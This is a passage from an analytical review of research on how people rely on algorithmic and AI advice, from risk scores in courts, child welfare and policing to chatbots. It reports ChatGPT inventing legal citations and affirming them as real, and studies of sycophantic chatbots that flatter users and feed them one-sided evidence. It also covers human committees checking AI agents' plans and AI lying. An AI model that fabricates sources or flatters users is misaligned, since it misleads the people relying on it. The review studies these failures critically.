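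A quarter of the participants estimated each person's risk, and the rest made the decisions. Asking the same people to do both would have drawn their attention to risk even without a score. The researchers treated the first group's average estimate as the risk that the second group perceived.

For loans, the score lowered the average estimated risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. But it also roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of estimated risk. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30%, for example, had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it. Overall, people who saw the score rejected 23.1% of loans, and people who didn't see it rejected 22.1%. In the researchers' simulations, rejections would have dropped to 15% if the score had changed only the estimates.

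The score made decisions about defendants depend more strongly on risk. It reduced the chance of detention by 6 percentage points for someone with an estimated risk of 30%, and raised it by 9 points for someone at 60%. Black defendants had higher estimated risks on average, so this change widened the simulated gap in detention between black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants didn't seem to notice this. Those who had seen a score were less likely than the others to say that decisions should depend on risk.

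Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people more attentive to risk. The loan result may have a simpler explanation. The people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score that the decision-makers didn't have. If the decision-makers largely ignored the score and still thought that the average applicant had a 38% chance of defaulting, their rejection rate would have stayed about the same without any extra caution. This explanation fits the defendant result less well, because the score clearly changed those decisions. Asking each decision-maker for a probability after the final case would help settle the question without affecting the earlier decisions.

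People may also misjudge how much weight a score deserves. In earlier experiments on the same two subjects, Green and Chen found that scores usually made lay people's predictions more accurate (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 2019). But participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it performed better.

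Advice about a risky choice doesn't always change people's willingness to take risks. In *Knowing When to Pass* (2022), Elder and colleagues had people decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from a more reliable AI, advice from a less reliable AI, or no advice. The advice improved their decisions but had little effect on how readily they took risks, and they gave it less weight than it deserved. People with the more reliable AI were more likely to follow advice to pass than people with the less reliable AI, but no more likely to follow advice to bet. The payoffs rewarded risk-taking, so participants already had a reason to bet, and advice to pass was more likely to differ from what they had already decided.

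## Records of real use, case reports and surveys

Participants' answers in Green and Chen's experiments did not affect whether anyone went to jail or got a loan. Officials who use similar scores at work make decisions with real consequences, so their records show how people treat advice when a mistake matters. But the records usually contain only the advice and the final decision, so they don't show what the official would have decided without the advice.

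Records of how often people agree with a computer's recommendations don't show how much the recommendations influenced them. Suppose a caseworker's decisions match the recommendations in 90 of 100 cases. She might have made all 90 of those decisions without the computer, or only 60, in which case it changed 30. The record also doesn't show whether any changes were for the better. The most informative field studies therefore use an accident or a change in the rules to estimate what people would have decided without the recommendations.

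### Child-welfare scores that a fault made wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that uses official records to score most calls from 1 to 20. A high score means the authorities are likely to place a child outside the home, or to receive another call about the child. If the predicted risk of placement was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", though workers could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

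Some scores then came out wrong because database queries returned zeros for information that was on file. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and compare them with what workers had seen and done.

The workers did use the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they didn't always follow it, investigating 66% of the calls that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

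The hotline workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score should have been higher for services, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers had therefore noticed families who needed help, which is stronger evidence of good judgement than agreement with a recalculated score.

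The 57% is harder to interpret. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and many of these calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, so the figure isn't a rate of commission errors. We also don't know how many of the calls workers would have investigated without the label. The recalculated scores may also reflect some hindsight, since details such as the suspected perpetrator sometimes changed after the call.

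De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. The workers heard the caller's account and could open the original records, which were correct even where the model had received zeros. They had also learned the job without a score, and workers hired later might not do as well.

### Judges who follow a score, and judges who don't

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies on their risk of reoffending. The sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail for those who scored below a cutoff. People just below the cutoff are nearly identical to people just above it, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation.

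*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people who scored just below a risk tool's cutoff for recommending an alternative sentence were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of all the people for whom the tool recommended one.

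Judges who rejected the tool's advice may have been weighing more than the risk of reoffending, even though their behavior looks like under-reliance. Young people get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. Rejecting the advice wasn't necessarily an error, because a prediction of reoffending isn't enough to determine the right sentence.

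The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders didn't change, there was no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again finds no detectable gain in public safety. It also finds that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young people would have received longer sentences.

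Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that, from June 2011, recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which defendants must post to leave jail before trial. Judges already saw whether an algorithm rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The ratings were calculated as before, so any effect of the recommendation had to come from something other than better predictions.

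Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants. Part of the rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm.

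McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only when she is lenient. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can tell whether a person she kept in jail would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, this lowers L, the loss from acting on wrong advice, at least for the judge herself.

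The Kentucky result is weak evidence of special trust in machines, because the recommendation came from the legislature and judges may have been deferring to lawmakers. Judges also often did not follow the recommendation. Just before the law, they released only 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so a 50% increase would raise that share to 48% and leave about half of these defendants with money bail.

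### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software adds up the weighted answers to give one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers keep the software's risk level in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 source, and the questionnaire has changed since, but officials gave about the same figure a decade later in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star.

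Eticas concludes that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. But at the time of the audit, officers could raise the level the system assigned and could not lower it. An officer who thought a level was too high had to keep it, and the record counted this as acceptance. The 95% acceptance rate could therefore include officers who disagreed with the system as well as officers who deferred to it.

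| In 100 cases | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the level is right | 80 | 60 |
| Thinks it is too high, but can't lower it | 15 | 10 |
| Thinks it is too low | 5 | 30 |
| Raises it | 5 | 5 |
| Recorded acceptance | 95% | 95% |

The first officer used her own judgement whenever the rules allowed it, while the second set his aside 25 times. The automatic level also reflects some of the officers' judgement, because they answer the questions themselves.

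The deaths are also hard to interpret. Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women whose risk police had assessed with VioGén. Judicial reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56%) had a negligible or low rating. In 2024, 83% of active cases had one of those ratings, so the ratings seem to have had some predictive value, though the two figures cover different years. The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. We can't tell from this evidence how many of the women an officer working without VioGén would have rated higher.

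Individual cases can show that contrary evidence was available. In January 2022 police accepted a low risk rating from their software for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours had heard her screams during the attack she reported, but they told reporters that nobody had interviewed them. This fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence. But a police force with too few officers might also have skipped the interviews without any software.

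A wrong score can also mislead the next person who is supposed to catch it, because a judge who relies on the same score as the police isn't an independent check on it. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her VioGén rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

Spain's VioGén system had 106,992 active gender-violence cases in November 2026, of which 1,046, or about 1%, were at high or extreme risk (Europa Press, *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género*, 2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is preparing a new protocol with additional risk factors, based on dozens of killings and attempted killings. Better factors could make the risk scores more accurate, but they won't show how far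 officers defer to the scores. To measure that, officers would have to record their own rating before seeing the automatic one, as the researcher Ujué Agudo suggests in The Star.

### A net benefit in breast screening

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison, at least on average. In the Swedish screening trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary reading, and produced no more false alarms.

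This result is compatible with the experiments on planted errors, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A trial measures the net effect of all the AI's advice, and most of that advice is good.

For example, two radiologists without AI would find 738 of 1,000 cancers. If the AI misses 100 of the 1,000, and this lowers the radiologists' detection rate on those 100 by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment, they find 32 fewer. If the AI raises their detection rate on the other 900 by 11 points, they find 99 more. The total is 738 − 32 + 99 = 805, the same percentage as in the trial. The 10% miss rate and the 11-point gain are assumptions chosen to match the trial's result, but they show how overall detection can improve even when radiologists do much worse on the cancers the AI misses.

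| Per 1,000 cancers | AI misses 10% | AI misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found where the AI is right | 99 | 55 |
| Cancers lost where the AI is wrong | 32 | 160 |
| Net change | 67 more | 105 fewer |

With identical readers, an experiment that plants errors in half the cancers would therefore make AI look dangerous.

Besides giving advice, the Swedish AI sorted the mammograms so that most had one reader and the riskiest had two. Some of the gain may have come from directing radiologists' attention to the right women, which doesn't depend on how well they judge the AI's suggestions.

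### Invented citations in court

Case reports provide the clearest examples of people accepting false output from a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

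This meets even the strict definition of automation bias. A search of an ordinary legal database would have shown that the cases were invented, and the airline's lawyers had already said they couldn't find them. Asking the chatbot again did little to verify the cases, because the answer came from the source in doubt.

Such errors can also reach people who never used the chatbot. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and the appeals judges suspected that AI had produced the citations. The trial judge trusted a lawyer's document, which isn't automation bias, though the lawyer may have shown automation bias in drafting it.

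Known cases of lawyers filing citations invented by AI can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, including those where they checked every citation. A thousand known cases would be 1% of 100,000 such filings, but only 0.01% of ten million. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It could rise because lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them use AI, or because opponents and judges have started to look for invented citations.

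Academic papers allow a better estimate, because anyone can count the papers and check their references. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted after peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. This rate covers all accepted papers, including any written without AI. If the invented references came from AI, the rate would be higher among papers written with it, but how much higher depends on how many authors used it.

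### Watching software developers at work

Observers can see what court records leave out, such as whether someone read the AI's answer before using it. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professional developers for an hour each. The developers chose their own projects, mostly used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

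The researchers started from a list of 239 biases. With a cognitive psychologist, they removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and things that weren't biases, which left 90 in 15 groups. They then divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and judged whether each one showed a bias. They also noted which actions the developers later undid, redid or discarded.

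| | 808 actions involving AI | 1,205 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coded as biased | 56.4% | 43.7% |
| Later reversed | 29.5% | 22.2% |

(The abstract says that interactions with AI made up 56.4% of the biased actions, but by the study's own counts they made up 46%.)

Automation bias belongs to a group the researchers call "suggester preference", which they found in 102 of the actions involving AI and in ten of the 14 developers. One developer who didn't want to deal with HTML asked ChatGPT for a complete program and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he got a version that ran, about seven minutes later. Availability falls within "memory bias", which the researchers found in 80 actions, such as choosing a solution because it resembled something the developer had done recently.

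They also saw under-reliance. After ChatGPT had given one developer a faulty answer, he dismissed its later, correct answer as more of the same.

These labels are a poor guide to whether a decision was bad. Developers reversed 29.8% of the AI-related actions coded as biased and about 29% of the others. For suggester preference, the figure was 22%. Reversals understate the harm, because a developer who trusts faulty code may never discover the fault, but they are the study's only measure of it. Some groups are also very broad. "Humanization", for example, includes thanking a chatbot, which is unlikely to harm a program.

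It is also unclear whether the AI caused the difference in the table, because developers chose when to use it and may have used it more for harder work. The researchers knew which actions involved AI when they looked for biases, and their significance tests treated 2,013 actions by 14 people as if they were independent.

Using the categories from an earlier study of developers without AI, Zhou and colleagues coded 47% of actions as biased, almost the same as the 46% in that study. Developers reversed 25% of their actions in Zhou and colleagues' study, compared with 53% in the earlier one. The comparison is rough because the people and projects were different, so it doesn't show that AI halved wasted work. But it gives no sign that developers with AI are more biased overall.

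### What people report about themselves

Surveys can reach many more workers than observers can, but they depend on people's accounts of their own thinking. In 2025 Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked 319 people who use generative AI at work to each give three examples of that use. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that they collected more than 900 examples. People who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output.

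The survey cannot support that headline, because researchers would have to test the same people more than once to show that they are losing a skill. The correlation could also arise because people trust AI most with routine tasks that it does well, such as correcting the grammar of an email, and these tasks need little critical thought. Thinking less would then be a sensible response to a low risk of error.

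*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested whether people know how much AI influences them, using 342 students at a Chinese university in spring 2026. They answered 24 reasoning and information questions, and 228 of the students could discuss each question with GPT-5.4 after giving a first answer. The experimenter planted no errors, but the model's final recommendation was wrong in 33.3% of cases. After each question, students rated how much the AI had influenced them.

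Half of the students with AI used it freely, and the other half answered questions about their reasoning before finalising each answer. Among those who used it freely, how much they said the AI influenced them correlated only weakly with whether their answer matched the AI's (0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Ren concludes that students tended to underestimate their reliance on the AI.

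The measure may explain part of this. It counts every final answer that matches the AI's as reliance, even if the student had chosen that answer before opening the chat. A student who truthfully says the AI did not influence such an answer therefore looks unaware of her own reliance. Comparing the ratings only with answers that students changed would be a fairer test.

Some of the reported figures also can't be right. Students who used the AI freely supposedly matched its recommendation 59% of the time and accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers. Since the AI was right in 66.3% of cases, they could have scored at most about 51%, but the paper gives their accuracy as 72.4%. The evidence that students underestimated their reliance has a similar problem. The paper reports average gaps between perceived and actual reliance of −0.22 in one group and −0.02 in the other. Each student was measured against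 the average of both groups, so the gaps in two equal groups must cancel out, which two negative numbers can't do.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, although people in the experiment with synthetic faces also misjudged their own reliance. Some overstated it, whereas Ren reports that students understated theirs, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adjusting them all in one direction.

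Lee and colleagues' survey is still useful for learning how workers see their own use of AI and which tasks they check least. Researchers could give the workers a few tasks like their own, with some wrong answers from the AI, to see whether those who report less critical thinking also miss more errors.

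## Whether assistance reduces or amplifies the biases people bring

Someone who rarely checks an AI's answers may still be more accurate with it than alone, and may also become more biased. Discussions of AI assistance often treat three questions as one: whether accuracy rises, whether a particular human bias shrinks, and whether people still correct the AI's errors.

AI assistance can make a person's judgments more accurate and more biased at the same time. Suppose a clerk guesses the weight of parcels, and half his guesses are 20 grams too high and half are 20 grams too low. His average error is 20 grams, but he has no overall bias because the high and low guesses cancel out. An AI's estimates are always 10 grams too high. If he settles halfway between his guess and the AI's, half his answers will be 15 grams too high and half will be 5 grams too low. His average error drops to 10 grams,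 but he now overestimates by 5 grams on average.

### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people between 23 July and 22 August 2026. The items included factual questions, possibly unsafe plans by AI agents, and conversations in which an AI might be lying. For each item, the researchers treated three people as a committee and took their most common answer as the committee's answer.

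Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. A third group worked through subtasks from Google's Gemini, which had often already filled in the answers. The researchers also had both models answer every item without human help.

| Type of help | Committee accuracy, all items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
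|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% alone, 61.7% with help | 7.3 points higher with help | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% alone, 64.5% with help | 11.5 points higher with help | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but committees with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Help raises average accuracy when the model's error rate is below the break-even rate and lowers it when the error rate is above. With candidate answers, the break-even rate is 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 16.1), or 31%. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of items, so accuracy fell slightly. With subtasks, the break-even rate is 44% and Gemini was wrong on about 37%, so accuracy rose.

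Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models find hard. If a model were wrong on only 10% of items and people behaved the same way, candidate answers would raise accuracy by about 5 points, but committees would catch only a fifth of the model's errors, down from more than a third without them. The higher accuracy would not make up for this if the committee's job is to catch errors. For example, people with help were more willing to approve plans, so their accuracy rose on safe plans but fell on unsafe ones, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

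Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in the tests of AI lying, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. They did worse than chance, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured. The rationales may have misled people, or the wrong answers may have been plausible enough to mislead both people and Sonnet.

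Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because they ran each condition as a separate study and their records don't show random assignment. The models that answered alone could search the web for some factual questions, but the versions that helped people could not. People therefore did not always see wrong advice on the items that the models answering alone got wrong.

The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups differently, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. People working alone may have looked those facts up, since the instructions didn't clearly forbid it.

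### A gap that good advice didn't close

To find out whether advice reduces a bias, researchers have to measure the bias before and after the advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did this with 50 US doctors in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. This is a different trial from the 2024 one in which GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses. Each doctor watched a video of a patient with chest pain. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman, both following the same script.

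The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment, and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For two questions, they all read the same advice, prepared in April 2023. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked for the other two.

| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
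| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Gap | 16 points | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points in both groups, so the gap between them barely changed. Goh and colleagues conclude that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias, which fairly summarizes the averages. But good advice that doesn't depend on the patient's race or sex should narrow the gap. If both groups had corrected 40% of their wrong answers, they would have scored 68% and 78%, a gap of 10 points. The actual net improvement was about 34% of the initial wrong answers for the white man and 47% for the Black woman.

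With 25 doctors per group and a single case, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap in either direction. The gap itself is also uncertain. An earlier study with the same videos did not find that doctors did better with the Black woman, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have behaved differently because someone was watching them. No doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

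The same design would work for anchoring or framing. Researchers could put a high number in one group's case notes and a low number in the other's, then see whether AI advice brings the two groups' estimates closer together.

### Biases that people learn from an AI

An AI can also give people a bias they didn't have. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

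The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces barely help predict people's answers, a network can do well by favoring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network then called every set "more sad". When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 points.

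Fifty new people then judged 300 sets. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers also shifted gradually, from 49.9% "more sad" before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last of six blocks. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no such shift.

This experiment is good evidence that people learn an AI's bias, but weaker evidence that AI amplifies the biases they bring. Practice had removed the new participants' slight initial bias before they interacted with the network. Glickman and Sharot also never trained a second network on the newly biased answers, so the experiment covers only one cycle of the feedback loop they describe, in which small errors snowball.

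The source's label mattered here, unlike in the experiments with synthetic faces and chest X-rays. When the network disagreed with people, they switched their answers 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% if they thought it was another participant. When the advice really came from participants, people switched 32% of the time if they thought it came from an AI and 11% if they knew the real source. The label may have mattered because of how competent people thought the adviser was. The human adviser here was just another participant, whereas the X-ray experiment used an experienced radiologist.

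An accurate AI can also improve people's own judgments. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They always gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't copy it. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by about 2 points. People said the accurate AI had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally large influences from both.

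Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, 100 people picked a white man 32% of the time before viewing these pictures and 38% of the time afterward. The rate didn't rise in a group who viewed abstract patterns instead. Pictures from a photo library with the same imbalance might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include any.

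### Errors that outlast the AI

If people learn a bias from an AI, they should still show it when the AI is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an easy task. People diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether simulated tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours.

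In the first experiment, 169 students misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples with the AI and 0.7 without it. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 participants, also tested people without the AI. The third used 40 samples in each phase, and the AI was wrong on ten of them.

| Group | First phase: errors on the 40/60 samples | Second phase: errors on the 40/60 samples |
|---|---|---|
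| Experiment 2, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the AI's errors after its help was removed. They also tended to apply its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Practising alone first didn't protect people once they had the AI's help, and neither did noticing its errors, which 81% of people in the third experiment reported.

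People could plainly see the contrary evidence, so this experiment meets the strict definition of automation bias better than most. Some may still have had a sensible reason to change their minds. The AI was right about every other kind of sample but kept contradicting them about one kind, so they may have wondered whether they had misunderstood the rule.

Vicente and Matute write that AI bias can have long-term effects on behaviour, but their participants did the second phase straight after the first. There are hints of the same effect elsewhere. In the dengue experiment, people's own first answers drifted towards those of an AI with too much dengue in its training data. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a follow-up to the tissue experiments, describes a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly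 seeing an AI's predictions. It also reports that warnings reduce the effect.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

The AIs in those experiments made errors that did not adapt to the user. Chatbots can adapt to each user, and many are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically how this could mislead even a perfectly logical person.

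Suppose a woman sees 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind it. She thinks "each number rises by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. If only even numbers from 2 to 20 are allowed, 8 sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. She asks a chatbot for another example and gets 8-10-12. If the chatbot had drawn it at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule, the chance of getting 8-10-12 would be 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The example would then multiply the odds of the narrow rule by 125, and she would be 99% sure of it.

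But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, it would have given her the same example under either rule. The example is then not evidence for either rule, and she should stay at 50%. She is wrong only about how the chatbot chose it. If the broad rule were true, a random example would almost certainly have contradicted her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples don't bring people as a group any closer to the truth. If 60 of 100 people favour one rule and 40 favour another, the chatbot can make all 100 nearly certain while leaving the split at 60 to 40. (The proof assumes that people's guesses reflect how likely each rule is on the evidence so far.)

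They tested the idea with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was "all even numbers", and people had three rounds to guess it and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot gave examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
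| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Praise alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since 11.8% of people found the rule when their chatbot was told to validate them enthusiastically but not told how to choose examples.

The result for confidence is clearer than the result for discovery, where the difference between examples that fitted people's guesses and examples that contradicted them could easily be due to chance. Everyone used a chatbot, so we don't know how people would have done by testing their own examples. Earlier research on this puzzle found that people mostly test sequences that fit their guess, so the ordinary chatbot may have preserved a human bias instead of making it worse.

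### Sycophancy in politics and personal disputes

Overconfidence is harder to define outside puzzles. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the first experiment used GPT-4o and gun control, and the second added GPT-5 and three more topics, including abortion and immigration. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect.

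One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, and validation drove people's enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. People also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were unlikely to discount the sycophantic chatbots' agreement. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average in traits like intelligence and empathy. A chat about politics gives no grounds for that belief, so it is a clearer sign of error than a more extreme opinion, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

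*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people. After one interaction with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. In one experiment described in the 2025 preprint, 804 people read a dispute and then a reply that either took the user's side or matched most other people's view of it. The majority view is a rough standard for who was right, though a majority can be wrong about a quarrel.

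Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much weaker effects. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by instructing it to be objective, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic, or by giving it no extra instructions. Then 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. People changed their ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions whichever version they had, and their average change in confidence didn't differ significantly between versions either.

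People's confidence dropped in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the version with no extra instructions, although the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The version with no extra instructions was also fairly sycophantic, siding with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions, so there was less contrast to detect.

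People liked the objective version less and rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. But when a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions and the ordinary one on 59.6%. Companies that tune chatbots to users' ratings may therefore make them worse at correcting users.

### Whether biased users make chatbots more biased

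If a chatbot picked up its user's way of reasoning, each could reinforce the other's biases. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether chatbots pick up a user's way of reasoning, using eight older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured nine biases by how much a model's decision changed when a question was worded to trigger the bias, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum).

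Each model answered with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after one of 24,300 messages that showed a particular bias. This splits the total effect in two:

Total effect = effect of any message + effect of its biased content

For the smallest Llama model, the average score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a message therefore raised the score by 0.086, and making it biased lowered the score by 0.035, for a net increase of 0.051. In six of the eight models, the score was higher after a biased message than with no message, by 0.022 to 0.051. It barely changed in GPT-4o and fell in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

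Models didn't selectively copy the user's bias. A message that showed availability bias, for example, was no more likely to increase availability bias than other biases. Availability was one of the two biases that biased messages reduced most. The only bias that rose consistently across the models was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take.

This result is evidence against a simple loop in which a user's vivid memory makes the chatbot rely on vivid examples too. But the experiments on sycophancy suggest that a chatbot can endorse a user's conclusion without copying the user's reasoning. Language models also wrote and vetted the messages, and real users may express their biases less obviously. The study covers one exchange and no human decisions, so it can't show whether anyone ended up more biased.

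### Chatbots that argue back

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a mistaken belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterarguments tailored to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The reduction persisted two months later, and participants also became less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues have since published a correction archive for the data, and the archive's description still gives the 20% figure.

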